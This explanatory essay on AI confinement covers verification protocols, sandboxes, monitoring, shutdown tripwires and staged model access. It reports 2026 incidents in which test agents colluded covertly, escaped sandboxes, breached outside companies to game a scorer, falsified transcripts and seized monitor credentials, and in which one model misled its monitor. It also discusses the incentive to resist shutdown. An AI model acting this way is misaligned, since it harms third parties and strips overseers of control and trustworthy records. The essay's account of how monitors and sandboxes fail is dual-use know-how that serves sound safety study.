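It is hard to know which judgements are correct. Negozio compares the problem to that of a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students give the same answer, while liars who haven't agreed on a story probably don't. The protocol therefore looks for the largest group of systems that usually agree with each other, and treats that group's majority view as the truth.

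Negozio supports this with a theorem. Suppose two honest systems make mistakes independently, with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂

If each makes a mistake 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of the items. The theorem assumes that any pair with at least one dishonest member agrees on exactly half. With n systems and m items to judge, the protocol then picks out exactly the honest ones with a probability of at least

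1 − n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²)

where γ is a safety margin that has to be less than half the gap between the two rates of agreement. With ten systems, 200 items and a margin of 0.15, this comes to about 99%.

The protocol depends mainly on the assumption about dishonest pairs, which seems unlikely to hold. Negozio argues that isolated liars can't settle on the same lie because there are countless possible lies and only one truth. But all of these systems have the same goal of getting out, and a very simple dishonest policy is to approve every proof. Two systems that follow it always agree without communicating. If they outnumber the honest systems, they form the largest group, and the protocol treats their votes as the truth.

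Negozio states several other limits. The protocol needs superintelligences that are very different from one another, and the paper does not explain how to build them. It also assumes that the confinement problem is solved, without explaining how to build a box that holds. More boxes increase the chance that at least one system escapes. If each box had a 2% chance of failing, 20 independent boxes would have a 33% chance of at least one failure. If no system can fully align itself, the process runs forever and releases nothing.

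### A proof about all programs

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program, whether ordinary or superintelligent, can read code an AI has written and decide correctly in every case whether running it would harm anyone.

The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no program can always determine which will happen. Suppose there were such a program, called Halts. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to determine whether P would finish if given its own text as input. If Halts outputs yes, D runs forever, and if it outputs no, D stops. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D finishes, Halts must have output yes, so D runs forever. If D runs forever, Halts must have output no, so D finishes.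 Both cases are contradictory, so Halts can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the question of harm to this one:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes and correctly answers whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input y. Write a new program W that first runs T on y in a harmless simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
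3. W causes harm if T finishes on y, and otherwise it never gets that far.
4. By applying Harm to W, anyone could find out whether T finishes on y. Since T and y could be anything, Harm would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.
5. So Harm can't exist.

The proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. W can be a few lines longer than T, and T can be as simple as a search for a number with some unusual property. Although the paper's title refers to superintelligence, the result applies equally to a spreadsheet macro, and a similar argument rules out a perfect virus detector. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so one could in theory run a program until it stopped or repeated a state. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many for this to work in practice.

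The theorem shows that any checker covering all programs must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer, but the operator can choose which kind of mistake to accept. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove harmless will never let a harmful one through, though it will also reject some harmless programs, possibly including very useful ones.

An operator can also judge a program's actions instead of the program itself. Suppose an AI controls a building's heating, and all it can do is send a temperature to a simple device that ignores any value outside 15 to 25 degrees. Nobody needs to know how the AI works or whether its calculations will ever finish. Even if the AI were a superintelligence planning serious harm, the worst it could do through this device would be to make the building uncomfortable.

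### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) develop this reply into a proof that a computer can check. They prove that the program around the AI, which receives the model's requests and carries them out, enforces a policy whatever the model requests. They don't try to prove anything about the AI itself. The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and assumes only that each action belongs to one of the types on a fixed list.

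The policy is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on each step the program takes. Here s is the state of the program before the step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the resulting effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the policy forbids an action, the program can reject it, and e is then an event with no effect.

Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the program obeys the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that the detailed program starts in a state that matches the model's starting state, and that each of its steps matches a step of the model with the same action. The match must also ensure that if the model's step obeys the policy, the program's step does too. By induction, the program obeys the policy at every step.

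The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small program for running agents, using a list of four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in a chosen folder, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Commercial language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

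The result is stronger than anything testing a model can provide, because it doesn't weaken as the model becomes more capable. But it holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified program, and a fault in the operating system or the processor may offer another route. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux fault that could give an ordinary program far greater privileges and went unnoticed for almost a decade. They recommend also running the verified program inside a conventional sandbox.

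The policy also has to express what its writers meant. In one test, the agent had an ability that the standard policy template didn't mention. When the language model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the relevant part of the template empty, so the rule held only because it applied to nothing. The specification passed all the quality checks and the final proof, but nothing restricted that ability. When the language model could not see the code, it adapted the template to cover the ability.

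Proofs of this kind don't cover what the AI's words mean. A policy can ensure that messages go only to approved people, but not that the messages are true. Such a policy would therefore not protect Yudkowsky's gatekeeper.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the list of actions is. Moon and Varshney warn that it fails if the list includes a general command line. An action such as "read a file in this folder" has a limited effect, and the checker can verify the folder. "Run this command" can do almost anything, because the command can contain an entire program. To separate harmless commands from harmful ones, the checker would have to judge arbitrary programs, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible. It could instead reject every command it can't verify, but that would again limit the agent to a restricted list.

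The command line is what makes programming agents so useful. With it, an agent can install software, run tests, search thousands of files and write new tools as it needs them. But anyone who wants all of that has to give up proof that those actions are safe and rely on isolating the machine instead.

### What a sandbox consists of today

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its website. The agent needs a copy of the code, a command line for running tests and perhaps access to a site for downloading standard software packages. It doesn't need the customer database, the payroll or the rest of the internet. Engineers enforce these limits with several tools, most of which are older than language models. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, whom the system has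 to restrict no matter what they type.

| Part of the sandbox | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, programs and network connections the agent can see | The agent shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, and that core may have a fault |
| Control groups | How much memory and processor time the agent can use | Harmful actions may need very little of either |
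| System-call filter | Which requests the agent's programs can make to the operating system | A permitted request may contain a fault |
| Virtual machine | Gives the agent its own operating system on simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware may have a fault |
| Network allowlist | Which internet addresses the agent can reach | The agent can send secrets to an approved address |
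| Permissions | Which tools, accounts and passwords the agent can use | The agent can misuse whatever it has permission to use |
| Human approval | Which sensitive actions go ahead | People get tired of the requests and approve them without reading |

Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolation, relies mainly on namespaces, control groups and system-call filters. Firecracker starts small virtual machines, which isolate the agent more strongly because it doesn't share the core of the host's operating system. For the website repair, the company would probably use a fresh virtual machine containing only the code, with access to one download site and no passwords. When the agent finished, a programmer would read the changes and copy them out of the machine. She could still miss a subtle fault, because the output would be a few hundred lines of code rather than a single bit.

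Many agents that people run at home have much weaker protection. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, including two designed with security in mind. All four gave the model trusted instructions and untrusted material, such as web pages, in the same text. They also ran file access checks with the same privileges as input processing, so an attacker who took over the input processing could also interfere with the checks. Security rules were often written instructions to the model, which later text can cause the model to ignore.

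The designs differed in how tightly they confined the agent. IronClaw, one of the two security-minded agents, runs some of its tools in a restricted environment that can reach only a working folder and approved web addresses, though tools it calls through a separate server are not restricted this way. NemoClaw, made by the chip company Nvidia, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, limits it to certain folders and keeps passwords where the agent can't reach them directly. Even so, a user or an attacker could add arbitrary tools or replace a trusted tool with a malicious one. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques from operating systems would fix many of the weaknesses they found, but that some useful abilities remain insecure by design.

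Sandboxing one agent may not be enough if that agent can pass work to others. An agent without internet access could ask one with access to send a message, which is why Lampson required a confined program to call only programs that were trusted or also confined. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the same principle to whole markets of agents that trade services, keeping each market separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through vetted gateways. A person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected anything outside, which would be a lot of work in a busy market.

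## Monitoring and stopping a running system

Runaway behaviour occurs when an AI system exceeds what its operators authorised and acts too quickly for people to stop it. Operators confine a system to prevent this, and monitor it in case the confinement fails.

The number of actions a group of agents can take before it stops is

N = n × r × t

where n is the number of agents, r is how many actions each takes per minute, and t is the delay in minutes. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 10 actions a minute, and a review comes after 30 minutes. By then they have taken 300,000 actions. A person reading one action per second would need about three and a half days, without sleep, to get through the record. The delay includes the time it takes to notice a problem, to decide that it is serious and to stop every agent.

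### What operators can watch

The simplest thing to check is what people ask for. A filter on requests can catch a customer who asks for malware, but not an agent that receives an ordinary task and carries it out in a harmful way.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. A second model can read this text and may find a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from Anthropic, in which the chain of thought did not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in this text. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some of the company's training runs scored the chain of thought by mistake.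 Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

Tool calls show what an agent does, but a single call rarely shows why. Downloading a file can be a normal part of programming or a step in stealing data. Network traffic shows which machines an agent contacts, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning, though a harmful message to an approved service can look like routine use. A sudden rise in computing power use might mean that someone has started extra copies of the system, but some harmful actions, such as deleting a database, take almost no computing.

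Because each of these signals has gaps, OpenAI now combines several. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, tool calls and order of events. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

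### Tripwires and off switches

A tripwire acts without waiting for a person, so it can cut the delay to almost nothing, but it can also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, the 1,000 agents in the example would cause 300 false alarms in half an hour. Operators can accept the stoppages, make the test less sensitive, or have a person check each alarm first, which brings the delay back. People can also dismiss real warnings, as Anthropic found when its reviewers mistook some warnings about faulty training tasks for false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use.

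Interruption pauses a system so that its operators can examine it and perhaps let it continue, while shutdown ends the run. For a group of agents, operators may also have to find other running copies and cancel any passwords the agents have obtained. Neither measure undoes what the system has already done, such as stealing a file, and a program that an agent has published may already be running on other people's machines.

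A more capable system might also resist shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it will fail if someone switches it off. The same is true of almost any other goal. A tripwire triggered by signs of dangerous ability could therefore come too late, because a system with that ability might be able to prevent its own shutdown.

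Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in March 2026 that developers make shutting down an AI system's main goal. Its second goal would be useful work, which it would do for as long as it couldn't shut itself down. The system would run in an inner sandbox within an outer one. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible, while the inner one would be weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system escape and reach a simple off button just outside it. For example, developers could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If the system ever gained unrestricted access to the web, its best option would be to go straight to that page. The system would therefore look for this tripwire, whereas a system might try to avoid an ordinary one.

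Conitzer raises several objections himself. Developers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and make sure each one opens the inner sandbox. If they overlooked the ability to manipulate people, a manipulative system could stay switched on and do harm through its conversations. The goal is also hard to state safely. A system might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. A company whose system keeps switching itself off might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, until the safeguard no longer works. If the system did useful work for years, society might come to depend on it before it suddenly worked out how to switch itself off.

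The most serious objection for current models is that developers can't insert a goal directly. They have to train the system, and a trained system can appear to have the right goal in tests but behave differently elsewhere. A model that has also learned to complete every task might delay its shutdown until it had finished its work. Events in July 2026 gave some support to this worry.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

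OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters it uses for customers, so safety depended largely on confinement. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and the agents were not supposed to communicate with each other.

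Both restrictions failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and copied private code.

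Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. OpenAI had not given the research model the goal of cheating, but it found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded the model for similar shortcuts.

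Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how much the company had seen before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
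| 5 July | Agents had administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt service came online. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

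The agents were much slower than those in the example of 300,000 actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the weekend of the attack. Spread evenly over two days, that is about six a minute, so a review after 30 minutes would have come after fewer than 200 events. The activity was actually less even, and the total number of actions was higher, but people could still have kept up with it. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the attack to its own test.

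The alert of 19 July shows how much a delay of a few hours can matter. Before responders began stopping the test, agents had taken control of a machine in OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

To stop the agents, OpenAI cancelled the test, cut network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model.

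OpenAI then extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing, which it had largely left out before. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that combined hour, the agents in the example could take 600,000 actions. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions.

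The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitor.

The records that monitors rely on may also be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, so the two findings may concern different records. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

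OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running internal model after seeing failures that its usual tests had missed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, until it had assessed each use. In August it announced that it had paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also took these steps because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI classes as critical.

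### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been looking for a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the text.

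Opus 4.7 gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress criticised the company because the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's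 own systems would ever have found the incidents.

The first review also missed an incident, which Anthropic reported in a later assessment. This fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The AI agents that carried out the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

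Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the targets were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that had stopped on its own continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now describes both the models' biased reasoning and their recklessness as forms of misalignment.

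The company tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that judges actions partly by the agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

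Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused hacking tests by outside partners, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then added a tripwire that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. Partners must now check that the sandbox is sealed and each task has a solution. They must also give limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of just telling it that there is no connection. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments remained paused.

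### OpenAI's September incident

OpenAI's research environment failed again on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused both the training and the internal use of its most capable models. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake, since the pause began on the 20th.)

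The pause lasted 11 days. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It says it found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

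The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published the results of an earlier pilot review. The outside reviewers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

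### Repairable faults or weakening confinement

One explanation for these incidents is faulty set-ups. Anthropic left a connection open, and the September incident began with a configuration error. In July, OpenAI gave persistent agents unsolvable tasks and a shared service, and its staff didn't stop the test after the warning in June. The companies had also removed protections they use for customers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and surrounding software from its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside the task by more than 99%. On this view, engineers can close the connections, replace the unsolvable tasks and respond to alarms.

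The other reading is that confinement becomes weaker as models become more capable. In July the agents found previously unknown faults, and they got back on the internet soon after OpenAI repaired the first ones. Agents found more unknown faults in September, when the company was deliberately looking for them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

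The first reading fits Anthropic's incidents better. Its models used basic techniques, and a less capable one could have gone through the same open connection. The second fits the July attack better, because agents that could not find new faults would probably have stayed inside. But a more capable model is not always more likely to attempt harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results predict behaviour on the real internet.

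Both readings support several layers of defence, but the layers have to be independent. Tomašev and colleagues set the same condition in their proposal for markets of agents. If each of three layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single fault can disable all three, they may fail together close to one time in ten. OpenAI's monitoring tool was a separate layer from the sandbox, but on 19 July agents that had escaped the sandbox also obtained credentials for the monitor.

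## Restricting who can use a capable model

Anthropic and OpenAI could repair their sandboxes in 2026 because they controlled the machines and the models. The case for capability limits also depends on its fourth premise, that everyone able to run a dangerous system applies the limit. No company can make outsiders do that, so companies try to keep the number of people who can run such a system small and to know who they are.

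### How companies decide who gets access

Developers can release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations that secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, or working attack, for a publicly known flaw in Windows. Organisations often take weeks to install a repair, so an attacker with such a model could easily strike before they finish. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June.

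In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's ordinary models block most hacking work because the same skills can be used for attack or defense. Professionals can now apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. The table combines details from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

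| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Proof of identity |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Proof of the business, logins that resist phishing, controlled credentials |
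| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids | Also tests where a mistake could endanger lives or markets | Review of each applicant with the US government |

Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers by testing Claude Opus 5.5 with the same weights but different filter settings. The model made five attempts at each of ten simulated hacking operations. Help Net Security reports that without membership, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the Defense settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the Red Team settings, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times.

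The checks have to take place outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later Mythos-class models found that one of them accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5. That model might accept a criminal's claim that he is testing his employer's network. Companies also ban accounts, but a banned customer can come back under another name, so they look for patterns of misuse across many requests. To do this, Anthropic began keeping data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that paying users of earlier models could opt out of data retention, an option that regulated industries require.

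People who were not vetted can also get into a restricted model. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, members of a private online chat group accessed it with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Checking the contractor's identity would not have stopped them, because the credentials were real.

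### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic next released one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, introduced Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, classifiers look for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and pass them to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any forbidden request.

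Within weeks, however, the US government imposed export controls on the models because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. They returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. The first safeguards had failed, but Anthropic could still withdraw the models from everyone, change the safeguards and restore access.

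Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again with identical weights. Anthropic had reduced the false alarms that developers had complained about. But Fable still scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a programming benchmark whose tasks involved no hacking, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the release. The post also notes that, according to the system card, every successful attack on Fable's safeguards had run on the fallback model, so attackers who got through were using a weaker model than the one they wanted.

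Both versions have become easier to use since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards equally robust. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes. Anthropic also opened it to verified security teams in the US public sector on 30 November, according to the company's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

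Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining a verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. This restricts what customers can do with the model instead of who can use it, so they get help with repairs but can't give it arbitrary instructions. A customer could still learn of a flaw in code that other people use and attack them before they fix it.

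### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra. It rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, OpenAI gave this rating because, under the right circumstances, the model can find unknown flaws and devise new attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

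The first users were companies in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted organisations. Subscribers who had expected immediate access complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout". Companies that stage a release for safety therefore also face pressure from paying customers to shorten the delay.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised searches for security flaws. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive work such as simulated attacks. By default, their requests through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks, so a stolen password alone shouldn't be enough to gain access. OpenAI planned to give all Daybreak Red customers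 access to the model within weeks. It was also giving more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier.

After the July attack, OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. It tested the model on hard tasks where other services nearby were easy to break into but off limits. The model attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With safety instructions added, the observed rate fell to zero.

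The model OpenAI was withholding helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many criminal groups could afford such a search if they had the model.

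### Theft, imitation and independent development

The most direct way around a restriction on who can use a model is to steal its weights. A company can encrypt the file that contains them, give only a few employees access to it and limit how much data can leave the machines that hold it. Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes and those machines can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would then need 50 days to copy the file over the network, which gives the company time to notice. But the delay only helps if the company is watching, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July.

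In October 2026, researchers from a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data but not the weights or source code. Anthropic says it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. The outer defences failed, so keeping the weights apart from ordinary business systems seems to have mattered.

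Someone without the weights can imitate the model instead, by asking it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. The training works as in Karpathy's small program, except that the new model learns to predict the stronger model's answers instead of a list of names. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch, though the imitator also has to pay for training and needs a reasonably good model to begin with.

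Anthropic says that distillation takes place on an industrial scale and can reproduce its models' abilities without their safeguards. OpenAI has also reported groups trying to distil its models. Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* described how, when Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's software already looked for customers who seemed to be harvesting answers and sent their requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic has since stopped customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The company claims that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%, so they would need an operation 10 to 100 times as large to collect as much as before.

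Blocking dangerous questions only partly protects a model from imitation. If Fable passes every request for an exploit to a weaker model, an imitator gets no examples of Fable's exploits. The imitator can still collect Fable's answers to ordinary programming questions, which teach much of the same skill.

Another developer can build a model of similar ability with its own data and chips, without stealing or imitating an existing one, and then publish the weights. Anthropic has tried to avoid helping competitors do this. iTnews reported that Fable 5 contained a hidden measure that made it less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing leading model. In training the 5.2 models, Anthropic also limited gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. But these measures only affect developers who use Claude. If one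 capable developer publishes its weights, other companies' restrictions no longer keep the ability from the public.

### How long a restriction lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, for cyber tasks only. If the gap stays the same and applies to a hacking skill that companies first withhold in December 2026, open-weight models will gain that skill between April and July 2027. On the same assumptions, they would have reached the level of April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

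The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, so an open model with the same score may be worse at real work. Restrictions could also lengthen the gap, because rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use. But a company may have had a model for months before announcing it, so the gap measured from the announcement would be shorter than the gap measured from the model's creation. The estimates also cover only the best open models, which are often too large for an ordinary personal computer.

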